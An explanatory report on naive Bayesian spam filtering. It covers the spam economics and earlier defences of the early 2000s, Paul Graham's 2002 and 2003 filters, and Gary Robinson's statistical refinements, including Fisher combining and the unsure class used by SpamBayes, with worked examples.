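# Naive Bayesian spam filtering: how well a simple classifier worked against email spam, and how it came to be adopted

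## Spam in the early 2000s and the defences against it

A naive Bayesian spam filter is a program that sorts email by the words it contains. It learns how often each word occurs in spam and in wanted mail from messages already sorted by a person, then combines the words of a new message into one score. Researchers published the method in 1998, but few people adopted it. It spread quickly after the programmer Paul Graham described a version in an essay of August 2002, and it has since been known as the simple trick that largely solved spam. It is hard to say whether it earned that reputation, partly because people mean different things by "solved" and partly because other defences were already in use.

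In this report, spam means unwanted email sent indiscriminately to people with whom the sender has no current relationship, and ham means all other email. This definition of spam is close to the one used by TREC, a US-supported series of evaluations for text-search research. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) takes the TREC definition as its starting point. Some messages are hard to classify. In *Spam, Spam, Spam, Lovely Spam*, the science writer Brian Hayes (2003) describes sorting five months of personal email by hand and finding 1,571 certain spams and 287 doubtful cases among 6,028 messages.

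### Why spam pays, and where a filter can sit

Sending a message to a million strangers costs almost nothing. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) put the lowest going rate at about $200 per million messages, or a fiftieth of a cent each, and Hayes had received a spam offering to send a million for $99. According to the internet campaigner Brad Templeton, this is partly because each end of an internet connection pays its own costs, so the recipient's side bears some of the expense of unsolicited mail, but the main reason is that email is a very cheap way to communicate.

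Graham estimated that spam drew at best 15 replies per million messages, compared with 3,000 per million for catalogues sent by post. At $200 per million messages, 15 replies cost the sender about $13 each, which many products can bear. If a million recipients each spend one second deleting a message, they lose about 278 hours in total. Cranor and LaMacchia (1998) observed in *Spam!* that some people already received so much spam that they had trouble finding the mail they wanted. Spam then made up only about a tenth of all email, but its share reached as much as 80% by 2007.

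The sender's email program sends a message to an outgoing mail server, which looks up the server responsible for the recipient's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) and passes the message to it. The receiving server usually belongs to an internet provider, an employer or a webmail service, and holds the message until the recipient reads it. Each server along the way adds a line to the header, which records the sender, subject and route. Cormack likens these added lines to postmarks, and the sender's address to the return address on an envelope. The basic message format includes no check on the sender's address, so anyone can write a false one, and a determined spammer can also forge some of the lines that servers add.

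A filter can run on the provider's server or on the user's own computer. A server filter protects many people at once and can reject a message before delivery, but it usually has to apply the same criteria to everyone. A filter on the user's computer handles only one person's mail and can adapt to it, but by then the spam has already used the provider's bandwidth and storage. In either place, the filter commonly sends legitimate mail (ham) to the inbox and spam to a quarantine folder, which the user rarely or never checks.

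### Two kinds of error

A spam filter can miss a spam message, which then lands in the inbox, or produce a false positive by marking a legitimate message as spam. False positives are usually much more harmful. A missed spam is briefly irritating, but a legitimate message in quarantine may never be read, and the sender may take the lack of a reply as an answer.

Graham estimated that, for most users, losing a legitimate email is about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. He also noticed that as a filter improves, users become less likely to check what it caught, which makes each remaining false positive more dangerous. Keeping the rejected mail for review is only a partial remedy because, as the programmer David Mertz (2002) pointed out in *Spam filtering techniques*, a filter loses much of its use if somebody still has to read through a folder full of spam.

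The harm done by losing a legitimate message also varies greatly. In Cormack's examples, losing an advertisement from a frequent-flier programme hardly matters, and the owner of an electronic ticket will notice that it is missing and look for it, but losing a spouse's request to come home right away could be serious. People also misclassify mail. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users got about 3% wrong when sorting a random selection of their own incoming messages. A filter's losses have to be compared with those of a person rushing through a crowded inbox, who also deletes legitimate mail by mistake.

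Studies of spam filters often report recall and precision. Recall is the share of spam that the filter catches, and precision is the share of the messages it marks as spam that are spam. Suppose 100 spam and 100 ham (legitimate) messages arrive, and the filter marks 80 of the spam and 2 of the ham. Its recall is 80/100, or 80%, and its precision is 80/82, or about 98%. Precision also depends on the mix of mail. If the user received 1,000 ham messages for every 100 spam, the same filter would mark 20 ham messages at the same error rate, and its precision would fall to 80/100, or 80%.

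Neither number accounts for the unequal harm done by the two kinds of error, but weighting the errors can. Justin Mason, who wrote the filter SpamAssassin, gives guideline weights in *MAPS gets the TCR treatment, a public corpus, and a wedding* (2002): a false positive counts as much as 1 missed spam if the filter only tags the message, 9 if it bounces the message to the sender, and 999 if it deletes the message without notice. In the mailbox with 100 of each, the weighted total is 100 without a filter. With the filter above, the total falls to 20 + (2 × 9) = 38 if the filter bounces mail, a clear gain. If it deletes mail silently, the total rises to 20 + (2 × 999) = 2,018, and the user would be far better off without it.

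### The defences before 2002

The original remedy was to complain to the spammer's internet provider, which worked fairly well on the early internet. In 1994 the law firm Canter & Siegel posted an advertisement to 6,000 Usenet discussion groups and lost its internet access in the uproar that followed. By 2003, Hayes wrote, an expelled spammer could move to another provider or set one up. Complaining was also laborious, because most spammers forged their headers and tracing a message to its real source took some skill. Graham (2003) thought complaints still raised the cost of spamming a little, but spammers expected to lose their accounts and kept new ones ready.

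Blocklists let receiving networks decide which mail to refuse. The internet engineer Paul Vixie began publishing the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL), a list of network addresses that sent spam, which the non-profit Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) later maintained. A mail server could look up each incoming connection in the list and refuse mail from a listed address. The administrators of receiving networks chose to use the list; MAPS itself blocked nothing, as a former employee stressed in Spam Resource's *ramblings about maps and rbl* (2001). The users of these networks often had not chosen it, and neither had the innocent parties who shared an address range with a spammer. Slashdot's *MAPS RBL Is Now Censorware*, from December 2000, describes a listing that covered some 1,500 websites. One belonged to Peacefire, a group with no part in the spamming, which learned of the block from confused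 readers who could not reach its site.

Some of this damage was deliberate. Hayes explains that blocked customers were meant to press their provider to expel the spammer. A slide from the SpamAssassin project, *Accuracy and False Positives*, describes some blocklists as using false positives as a weapon.

A much-repeated statistic makes the blocklists' poor performance look more certain than it is. Graham (2002), in *Filters vs. Blacklists*, cited a study in which the RBL caught 24% of spam "with 34% false positives". Mason traced the study to the consultancy Giga Information Group and restated its figures as a recall of 24% and a precision of 17%. If blocking one ham message counts as much as missing 9 spams, those figures make the list about eleven times as bad as no filter. But Graham was arguing against blocklists, neither he nor Mason describes how Giga made the measurement, and the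 phrase is ambiguous. Mason's arithmetic fits a list that blocks 34% of all ham. If instead 34% of the blocked mail was ham, precision was 66%, which is still poor but much better than 17%. Graham later estimated that blocklists never covered more than about half of the servers that spam came from. That estimate seems a safer guide, and such coverage would still leave a lot of spam in the inbox.

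Hand-written keyword rules filtered messages by their content, and they were appealing because the first few worked so well. In an exchange on a network operators' mailing list, *Affects of the balkanization of mail blacklisting* (2001), one participant said that searching for phrases such as "Make Money" would remove 90% of spam, and another replied that if it were so easy they would not be having the conversation. Graham's experience supports both of them. The single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and only 1.2% of the legitimate mail. He then spent about six months writing more rules and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and that he lost more legitimate mail each time he made the rules stricter. Mertz's small set of rules also caught about 80% of spam, but with enough false positives that he had to keep checking his spam folders.

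A fixed rule is also easy to dodge. Hayes gives the example of a filter that rejects any message with "inkjet" in the subject line. A spammer can get past it by writing "i-n-k-j-e-t", but the filter blocks a friend who wants advice about a printer. Even a careful rule can misfire in ways its author did not foresee. Cormack wrote one to stop a flood of bounced messages from a spam campaign that had forged his address. It looked for quoted mail that carried his address without his name. It worked, but it also blocked a foreign embassy's answer about his visa application, because the embassy had quoted his inquiry and left out his name.

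Other systems, such as Pyzor, looked for copies of known spam rather than analysing the wording. They kept a shared database of digests, short codes computed from messages that other people had reported as spam. In Mertz's test, Pyzor flagged none of 1,851 legitimate messages but missed 971 of 1,916 spam messages. Spammers had learned to add random characters to each copy to change its digest, which accounts for many of the odd strings in subject lines of the period.

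SpamAssassin, which Mason released in 2001, was the most developed of the rule-based filters. It ran many tests on each message, added or subtracted points for each test that matched, and marked the message as spam if the total passed a threshold, typically 5. Cormack reproduces the tally for one spam that a later version of the program scored at 10.2: 1 point for a sender with no real name, 2 for a link to a .biz address, 7.1 for a linked site that appeared on two shared lists, and 0.1 for a missing recipient line. Because the score combined many tests, a legitimate message could contain a suspicious phrase without being marked as spam.

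SpamAssassin's documentation claimed that it sorted 99.94% of mail correctly. In Mertz's test, it missed 358 of 1,916 spams and flagged 5 of 1,851 ham messages, a recall of 81% and a precision of 99.7%. The test was somewhat harsh, because Mertz left out the optional network checks and his spam included many probable virus attachments, which SpamAssassin did not claim to catch. A year later, Graham wrote that good rule-based filters caught 90–95% of current spam and misclassified up to 0.5% of ham. The lasting weakness of such filters was that their rules were public and changed slowly. Cormack reports that spammers routinely installed the program, tested their messages against it and reworded them until they passed.

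### Learning from sorted mail

SpamAssassin already contained a good deal of learning. People chose which features to test and wrote the tests, but a genetic algorithm set the points, according to another of the project's slides, *Evolving a Better Filter*. Such an algorithm varies and recombines candidate solutions and keeps the ones that do best, in this case the sets of points that best separated spam from legitimate mail in a large collection sorted by hand.

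A word-counting filter also automates most of that choice. The user supplies training mail, messages already sorted into spam and ham, and the program works out which words distinguish the two. Nobody has to guess that "click" is suspicious, and when spammers change their vocabulary, the user can retrain the filter on the new spam without waiting for anyone to write a rule. However, someone has to sort the training mail, and the method assumes that future mail will resemble past mail. Cormack notes that this is doubtful when the messages that matter have yet to be written.

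The step from counts to a judgement is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of spam divided by the probability of ham. For a single word:

odds of spam after seeing the word = odds of spam before × (share of spam messages with the word ÷ share of ham messages with the word)

In Graham's collection the word "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97. Taken at face value, for a mailbox that receives equal numbers of spam and ham messages, that means odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. The odds before seeing the word were 1 to 1, so the word multiplies them by about 32. A mailbox that receives four ham messages for every spam starts at odds of 1 to 4, and the word raises them to about 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. One word is therefore not enough evidence to block a message. If a rule blocked every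 message containing "sex", about three of every hundred blocked messages would be ham in the first mailbox and about eleven in the second.

Graham complained that nobody, including SpamAssassin's developers, knew what a point in its spam score meant. A probability has a clear meaning even when it is wrong, and probability theory provides rules for combining it with other evidence.

### What "solved" could mean

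Calling spam a solved problem may mean that a filter catches nearly all of it while losing almost no legitimate mail, that spam seldom troubles ordinary users, or that spammers have stopped sending it. The evidence on naive Bayes has to be judged against each of these claims separately. For instance, a test on a fixed collection of mail can measure a filter's accuracy, but not how many people use it or whether spammers have lost money.

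Filters could work well without ending the spam problem. Graham was delighted with his filter's results but would not call the problem solved, because spam evolves. Five years later, in *Communications of the ACM*, Joshua Goodman, Gordon Cormack and David Heckerman judged that spam was "roughly under control" for users but an ongoing battle for the people who built the filters, at a time when most email sent was spam.

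Graham hoped that filters would eventually drive spammers out of business. If filters stop 95% of spam, only one message in twenty arrives, so a spammer must send twenty times as many to reach the same audience, and few have the margins to pay for that. This argument holds only if the cost of sending a message stays roughly the same and the few people who reply to spam use filters as good as everyone else's.

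## How a word-probability filter scores a message

A word-probability filter splits each message into tokens, looks up how often each token has occurred in the user's spam and ham, converts the counts into probabilities, combines these into one score and compares the score with a threshold. If the user corrects a mistake, the filter updates the counts, which changes later scores. The popular filters of 2002 and 2003 departed from the textbook method at several of these steps, mostly because their developers had tried the changes and found that they worked.

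### The textbook calculation

A word's likelihood ratio is the factor from Bayes' rule: the share of spam messages with the word divided by the share of ham messages with it. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by this ratio for every word in the message:

odds of spam after seeing the words = odds before × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × … × ratio for word n

An exact calculation would require the frequency of this particular combination of words in spam and in ham, which is hard to estimate because most long combinations occur only once. Naive Bayes instead assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within ham. Under that assumption, the share of messages in each class that contain the whole combination equals the product of the shares that contain each word, which a filter can easily count. The assumption is false, since words such as "free" and "offer" tend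 to appear together, but this harms classification less than one might expect.

Suppose the training mail consists of 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages. "Unsubscribe" occurs in 300 of the spam and 20 of the ham, so its spam-to-ham ratio is 15. "Free" occurs in 400 and 100, a ratio of 4, and "tonight" in 5 and 50, a ratio of 1/10. If the user receives as much spam as ham, the odds that a message with all three words is spam are 15 × 4 × 1/10 = 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If the user receives four ham messages for every spam, the odds are 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

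Programs usually add logarithms instead, because the product of several hundred small numbers can become too small for a computer to store. The natural logarithms of the three ratios are 2.708, 1.386 and −2.303, which add up to about 1.79, the logarithm of 6. In this form the method is a lot like SpamAssassin's, since each word has a fixed number of points, positive or negative, and the filter compares the total with a threshold. But SpamAssassin's genetic algorithm adjusted the points for all its tests together, while naive Bayes calculates each word's points from that word's counts alone. This makes training very fast, because the program only has to count.

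Raw counts cause trouble when one of them is zero. A word that appears in 3 spam messages and no ham has an infinite ratio, so any message containing it would be classified as spam, whatever other words it contained. The usual remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds two imaginary messages to each collection, one with the word and one without. With 1,000 real messages in each collection, the ratio becomes 4/1,002 divided by 1/1,002, which is 4. Smoothing can mislead when a word appears in neither collection. If the training mail has 1,000 spam and 4,000 ham messages, such a word gets a ratio of about 4 merely because the ham collection is larger. Textbook classifiers avoid this by fixing a vocabulary in advance and skipping every other word.

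Two versions of the textbook method are in common use, and McCallum and Nigam wrote *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* to clear up the confusion between them. The first version records only whether each word is present or absent, so missing words also affect the score. If 40% of spam and 10% of ham contain "free", a message without the word has its odds of being spam multiplied by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. The second version counts occurrences and ignores missing words. It treats a message as a series of draws from a bag of words, and estimates each word's probability as its share of all the words in the spam or ham collection. A word four times as common in spam multiplies the odds by 4 each time it occurs, so three occurrences multiply them by 64.

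Schneider, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Anti-Spam E-Mail Filtering*, applied both versions to spam and found that Laplace smoothing made the presence version worse. Such details can change a test result. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, which compares five versions of naive Bayes, says that the literature on spam does not always acknowledge that there is more than one.

### Graham's recipe of 2002

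Graham started with about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ham messages of his own. His program read each message in full, including the headers and any HTML or JavaScript. Letters, digits, dashes, apostrophes and dollar signs formed tokens, and any other character ended one. The program ignored case and skipped tokens made up only of digits. It also skipped HTML comments without treating them as breaks, so a word with a comment inside it still counted as one token.

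Because the filter analyzed the whole message, including its HTML, it found clues that people were unlikely to think of. For example, the token "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

The program counted every occurrence of a token, then calculated its spam probability p as follows:

b = occurrences in spam ÷ number of spam messages (at most 1)

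g = 2 × occurrences in ham ÷ number of ham messages (at most 1)

p = b ÷ (b + g), but never below 0.01 or above 0.99

Graham doubled the ham counts to reduce false positives, and he chose the factor of 2 by trial and error. Suppose a token occurs 40 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 ham messages. Without the doubling, its spam probability would be 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. With it, the probability is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67. The doubling halves the token's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2, but it makes no difference to a token that never occurs in ham. Graham explains that this helps separate words that occasionally occur in legitimate mail from words that almost never do.

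The limits of 0.01 and 0.99 serve as smoothing because they prevent any single token from deciding the classification. Graham's stated rule was to ignore tokens that didn't occur more than five times, but his code accepts a token if its spam count plus its doubled ham count is at least five. A token without a probability of its own gets 0.4, slightly on the innocent side, because "spam words tend to be all too familiar".

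To score a new message, the program picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

probability of spam = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

It marks the message as spam if the result exceeds 0.9.

In Graham's two-word example, "sex" has a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" has one of 0.99. Together they give 0.97 × 0.99 ÷ (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 ÷ 0.9606, or 99.97%. Using odds shortens the calculation to 32.3 × 99, or about 3,200 to 1.

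In the first spam that Graham analysed, all fifteen tokens had a spam probability of 0.99, which makes the odds 99 to the fifteenth power, a number with thirty digits. To give a more interesting example, he also printed an untypical spam that contained evidence both for and against its being spam. The table lists its fifteen tokens, with their probabilities rounded and converted into factors that multiply or divide the odds.

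| Token | Spam probability | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | × 99 |
| promotion | 0.99 | × 99 |
| republic | 0.99 | × 99 |
| shortest | 0.047 | ÷ 20.2 |
| mandatory | 0.047 | ÷ 20.2 |
| standardization | 0.073 | ÷ 12.6 |
| sorry | 0.082 | ÷ 11.2 |
| supported | 0.090 | ÷ 10.1 |
| people's | 0.090 | ÷ 10.1 |
| enter | 0.908 | × 9.8 |
| quality | 0.892 | × 8.3 |
| organization | 0.125 | ÷ 7.0 |
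| investment | 0.857 | × 6.0 |
| very | 0.148 | ÷ 5.8 |
| valuable | 0.823 | × 4.7 |

The seven tokens that indicate spam multiply the odds of spam by about 2.2 billion, and the eight that indicate legitimate mail divide them by about 237 million. The resulting odds are 9.3 to 1, equivalent to Graham's probability of 0.9027, which is just above the threshold.

Graham says that "republic" scored high largely because of Nigerian scam emails, and that such accidents tended to push scores in the right direction. He calls "enter" a genuine miss, because it usually came from unsubscribe instructions but was used innocently here, and says the method can tolerate quite a lot of misses. In this message, though, if "enter" is removed and not replaced, the odds fall to 0.95 to 1 and the spam gets through with a score of 49%.

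Another of Graham's example spams did get through his filter. It mentioned "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", which were technical terms from his own work, and "morris", the name of a friend. Each had a spam probability of 0.01. "Guarantee" and "prices" counted against the message, but the fifteen tokens together put the odds at about two quadrillion to one that it was legitimate, which shows that the formula can produce an extreme score even when it is wrong. Graham remarks that the message would probably not have passed anyone else's filter.

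### The assumption that half of all mail is spam

The combining formula has no term for how much of the user's mail is spam. Peters (2002), a programmer who worked on the Python language, looked into this in a message to Python's developers on 22 August 2002. Peters started from Bayes' rule, added the independence assumption and rewrote everything in terms of the probability of spam given each word. For two words X and Y, the weight for spam comes out as

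P(spam | X) × P(spam | Y) ÷ P(spam)

and the weight for ham has the same form. The probability of spam is the first weight divided by the sum of the two. Graham's formula lacks the division by P(spam) and by P(ham), which cancel out only if both equal 0.5.

In *Probability*, Graham illustrates the formula by supposing that 60% of people taller than 7 feet are basketball players, as are 72% of people carrying a basketball. For someone who is both that tall and carrying a basketball, the formula gives 79.4%. That is correct if half of all people play basketball. If only one person in a thousand does, a clue that raises the probability to 60% is extremely strong evidence, and the two clues together raise it to 99.97%.

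Graham's filter mostly avoids this problem because it divides each count by the number of messages in its own collection. Suppose a word occurs in 40 of 100 spam messages and 40 of 400 ham messages. Half of the messages containing the word are spam, but before the doubling, Graham's method gives the word a probability of 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, which is correct for a mailbox with equal amounts of spam and ham. His combining formula assumes the same equal mix. Apart from the doubling, the limits and the choice of fifteen tokens, the result is ordinary naive Bayes with starting odds of 1 to 1.

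A user with four times as much ham as spam should divide the final odds by 4, once. This would lower the score of the borderline message in the table from 90% to 70%, but it would barely change the score of a spam with odds of thirty digits. This may be why adding the true proportion was neither a clear gain nor a clear loss in a brief experiment that Peters (2002) reported in *Mozilla and summary of bayes calcs*. Peters had also guessed that Graham doubled the ham counts to make up for receiving twice as much ham as spam, but Graham replied that his inbox held about equal amounts of each.

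### The changes of 2003

Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, kept the combining formula but changed how the filter divided a message into tokens. The filter now preserved capitals and allowed exclamation marks within tokens. It kept full stops and commas between digits, so that prices and IP addresses stayed whole, and it split a price range such as "$20-25" into two prices. It also marked tokens from the To, From, Subject and Return-Path lines and from web addresses, so that "free" in a subject line became "Subject*free". It ignored all HTML tags except those for links, images and fonts.

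These changes raised the number of tokens from about 23,000 to 187,000. The old filter gave every form of "free" a spam probability of 0.76. The new one gave 0.65 to "free" in the body of a message, 0.92 to "free!", 0.98 to "Subject*free" and 0.9999 to "Subject*FREE".

With a larger vocabulary, the same training mail provides fewer examples of each token, so new messages more often contain tokens that were not in the training mail. Graham's filter fell back on less specific forms of these tokens. If it had no probability for "Subject*free!", it looked up "Subject*free", "free!" and "free", and used whichever probability was farthest from 0.5.

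Graham also changed the probability limits, because too many tokens had reached them. "Dalco" appeared three times in his spam, and "optmails" appeared 1,223 times within web addresses. Neither appeared in ham, so both were assigned 0.99, and when a message contained more than fifteen such tokens, which ones counted was a matter of chance. Under the new limits, tokens found only in spam received 0.9999 if they had appeared more than ten times and 0.9998 otherwise, and tokens found only in ham received corresponding values near 0.

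Finer tokens also made the filter wrongly catch a message that the 2002 version would have let through, from someone in Egypt who had written entirely in capitals. Graham considered this a bug, because writing in capitals is one feature of a message but the filter had counted it again with every word.

SpamBayes, a filter that Python programmers began writing within weeks of Graham's essay, had the same difficulty with HTML. The project's *Background Reading* explains that tokens such as "font" and "table" tend to occur together, so the filter penalized legitimate HTML messages repeatedly. The developers got the best results by discarding most of the HTML. Splitting up web addresses in a special way immediately halved the number of missed spams. They also turned the number of recipients, rounded to the nearest power of two, into a token. They summed up their experience as "Stupid beats smart",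 since many cleverer ideas had made no difference or done harm.

### Robinson's correction for rare words

Graham dealt with rare words by means of a minimum count, two limits and a default of 0.4, all of which he chose by experiment. Gary Robinson, who ran a company that built reputation systems for the internet, replaced them with one formula. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, first defines the raw probability of a word w as

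p(w) = b(w) ÷ (b(w) + g(w))

where b(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and g(w) the share of ham messages that do. Unlike Graham, Robinson counts messages rather than occurrences, and does not double the ham.

If a word has occurred in one message, and that message was spam, p(w) is 1. Nobody would conclude that every future message with the word will be spam, because experience suggests that almost any word can occur in either kind of mail. Robinson's formula combines this background knowledge with the data:

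f(w) = (s × x + n × p(w)) ÷ (s + n)

Here n is the number of messages that contained the word, x is the spam probability assumed for a word with no data, and s is the weight of that assumption. The effect is the same as adding s earlier messages that contained the word, of which a share x were spam. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. For a word that has occurred only in spam, one message gives (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75, ten give 10.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.95, and a hundred give about 0.995. If no messages have contained the word, f(w) equals x.

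The formula follows from a standard result in Bayesian statistics. Treat each message containing the word as the toss of a coin that may be biased, with "spam" as heads. Describe the initial belief about the bias by a beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, u and v. After q heads in n tosses, the expected probability of heads on the next toss is

(u + q) ÷ (u + v + n)

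Replacing u + v with s, u with s × x, and q with n × p(w) gives Robinson's formula. The last replacement is an approximation, because n is a count of real messages while p(w) is calculated for the imaginary mailbox that is half spam.

The formula handles Graham's two troublesome tokens less crudely than his new limits did. If every occurrence of a token was in a separate message, "Dalco", with three occurrences, gets 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875, and "optmails" gets 0.9996. Robinson writes that replacing p(w) with f(w) made the results uniformly more reliable in testing.

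### Fisher combining

Even with better word probabilities, the combined score was still overconfident. When SpamBayes used Graham's formula, nearly all messages scored close to 0 or 1, including the ones it misclassified. Robinson's first alternative had the opposite problem. Its scores for spam and ham overlapped so much that the threshold had to be chosen carefully, and the best threshold varied from user to user.

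Robinson then used the statistician R. A. Fisher's method for combining the results of separate tests. The filter starts by assuming that the message is a random collection of words, each independent of the others, which Robinson knew to be false. It then calculates how unlikely the message would be under that assumption.

Fisher's method needs one fact from probability theory. If n numbers are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then −2 times the natural logarithm of their product follows the chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, a standard curve that statisticians have tabulated. The curve gives the probability that chance alone would produce a product at least as small as the one observed. In Robinson's article, H is this probability for the values f(w). Because 2n is always even, there is a short formula for it. Let P be the product of all the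 f(w), and let L = −ln P. Then

H = P × (1 + L + L²/2! + … + Lⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!)

In *spamprob combining*, Peters (2002) published a few lines of code that add up this series. Peters also restored the minus sign that Robinson had left out when he emailed the formula, since a chi-square value cannot be negative.

The calculation has to account for the number of words because the same imbalance is less likely to be due to chance in a longer message. Robinson (2002), in *chi-square*, gives an example in which 17% of the probabilities are abnormally high. Among six words, that is only one word, which is not unusual, but among a million words it could not plausibly happen by chance.

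A product reacts strongly to values near 0 and hardly at all to values near 1. Changing one factor from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the product ten times smaller, while changing one from 0.99 to 0.999 barely moves it. H is therefore good at detecting ham, whose typical words have low probabilities, and poor at detecting spam. To detect spam, Robinson repeats the calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w) and calls the result S. The final indicator is

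I = (1 + H − S) ÷ 2

| Words in the message | H | S | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly typical of ham | near 0 | near 1 | near 0 |
| Mostly typical of spam | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Many of both kinds | near 0 | near 0 | near 0.5 |
| Many, but all neutral | near 1 | near 1 | near 0.5 |

SpamBayes defines S as 1 minus Robinson's S and H as 1 minus Robinson's H, so a typical spam has a high S and a low H. Its final score, (1 + S − H) ÷ 2, equals Robinson's.

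For example, suppose a message contains three words with spam probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Their product is 0.144 and L is 1.938, so H = 0.144 × (1 + 1.938 + 1.878) = 0.693. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, whose product is 0.016, so S = 0.219. The indicator is (1 + 0.693 − 0.219) ÷ 2 = 0.737. Graham's formula would give 0.9 for the same three words.

The gap is much wider when strong evidence conflicts. Suppose a message has ten words at 0.99 and eight at 0.01, as might happen when a friend forwards a spam with comments. In Graham's formula, eight words on each side cancel, and the remaining two give odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, which is a spam probability of 99.99%. In Fisher combining, H is about 0.0002 and S is below 0.000001. Both are tiny because so many words of either kind would hardly ever occur by chance, which makes I equal to 0.50.

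Robinson credits the indicator to Peters, but it first appears on the project's mailing list in a message from another contributor, Rob Hooft. SpamBayes had until then divided S by S + H, in its own notation, which gave a decisive score even when neither number was large. With S at 0.20 and H at 0.05, for instance, there is little sign of spam, yet the old rule gave a score of 0.80. The new rule, proposed in *chi-squared versus "prob strength"* (Hooft, 2002), gives 0.57. In a test on 16,000 ham and 5,800 spam messages, it cut false positives from 29 to 17 but raised missed spam from 38 to 62. Peters tried it later the same day, found that it also helped on a different collection of mail, and adopted it.

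Unlike naive Bayes, the method reacts to neutral words. A word with a probability of 0.5 leaves the odds in Graham's formula unchanged, but adding ten such words to the three-word message above lowers its indicator from 0.737 to 0.602. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how far the whole message departs from a random mixture, but it means the result is not the probability that the message is spam. Peters (2003), in *How low can you go?*, warned that "only confusion" could come from reading the result as a probability.

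Robinson argues that Fisher combining also handles dependence between words more soundly than naive Bayes. Independence is part of the hypothesis being tested for rejection, so the calculation remains valid when words are dependent. That is correct, but a message full of related words can make the hypothesis look false without being spam. Robinson says only that the different handling of dependence may be one reason the method did better in the projects' tests.

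### The "unsure" class

Because conflicting or weak evidence ends up near 0.5, a filter with Fisher combining can sort mail into three classes instead of two. SpamBayes marks a message as ham if it scores below 0.20, as spam above 0.90, and as unsure in between. *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes* (Meyer, 2005) explains that the range is lopsided because false positives do more harm than missed spam. Any filter that produces a score could have a middle range, but in Graham's filter very few messages would fall into it, and many of the mistakes would fall outside it. Fisher combining moved most of what Peters called the "spectacular failures" of the older formula into the unsure class.

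A typical case is the first advertising email from a company the user does business with. It uses the language of spam, and the filter has no data yet on the company. SpamBayes' developers found that users generally agreed messages in this class were hard to categorise, and a little training usually resolved them.

Meyer writes that 1% to 5% of messages typically end up as unsure, and that users typically see no false positives. Meyer attributes the lack of false positives to the extra class rather than to a better program, since most messages that would have been false positives go to the unsure folder. The user has to correct more messages by hand than with a two-way filter, but has far fewer to look through, and is more likely to notice a legitimate message in a short list than in a folder full of spam.

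### Learning from corrections

Graham proposed that mail programs have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Anything the user deleted as spam would go into the spam collection, and everything else would go into the ham collection, so training the filter would take no extra work. New users could start with ready-made word counts and gradually replace them with their own.

Graham wanted each user to have separate word counts because the words that best identify legitimate mail differ from person to person. "Lisp", the programming language he worked in, occurred in much of his mail and none of his spam, so it was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Separate counts also let users decide what counts as spam, and they prevent spammers from testing messages against one filter that everyone shares.

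The choice of training mail matters more than its quantity. SpamBayes worked well after training on very few messages, and slightly worse after many thousands. It worked best with roughly equal numbers of spam and ham, even though the word formula corrects for the size of each collection. One likely reason is that a small ham collection lacks many ordinary words. Several users trained the program on recent spam and old ham, and it learned to treat any message dated 2001 as legitimate.

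A filter can be trained on every message or only on those it misclassified or was unsure about. Meyer recommends the second method, which did better in earlier tests and keeps the database small. In the 2005 TREC evaluation, however, a version of SpamBayes trained on every message did slightly better on one overall measure than a version trained only on mistakes and unsure messages, although the two versions also used different tokens.

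### Whether these filters are Bayesian

In September 2002 the news site Slashdot reported Robinson's objection that Graham's method did not seem to have "anything Bayesian about it". The discussion below the report, *More on Bayesian Spam Filtering* (2002), was partly hostile. Some readers pointed out that Graham had tested his filter, whereas Robinson's proposed improvements were untested. One of them granted that Robinson was basically right about the word "Bayesian", because Graham's formula leaves out the overall proportion of spam, but dismissed the rest as "academic quibbling".

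In a note to his 2003 article, Graham described his method as "a degenerate case of Bayes' Rule" with two simplifying assumptions: that words are independent, and that nothing is known in advance about how likely a message is to be spam. The first assumption is common in text classification, and classifiers that make it are called "naive Bayesian". He made the second because the proportion of spam in his mail changed so much from day to day, and even from hour to hour, that an average seemed worthless as a predictor. He accepted that including the proportion could improve a filter if it was consistently very high or very low.

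Robinson and Graham used the word "Bayesian" in different senses. For Robinson, Bayesian statistics concerns degrees of belief, and a Bayesian method must combine prior knowledge with data in a principled way. f(w) does this, but Graham's hand-picked limits and default of 0.4 do not. For Graham, it was enough that the combining step follows from Bayes' rule, and Peters' derivation confirms that it does under Graham's assumptions.

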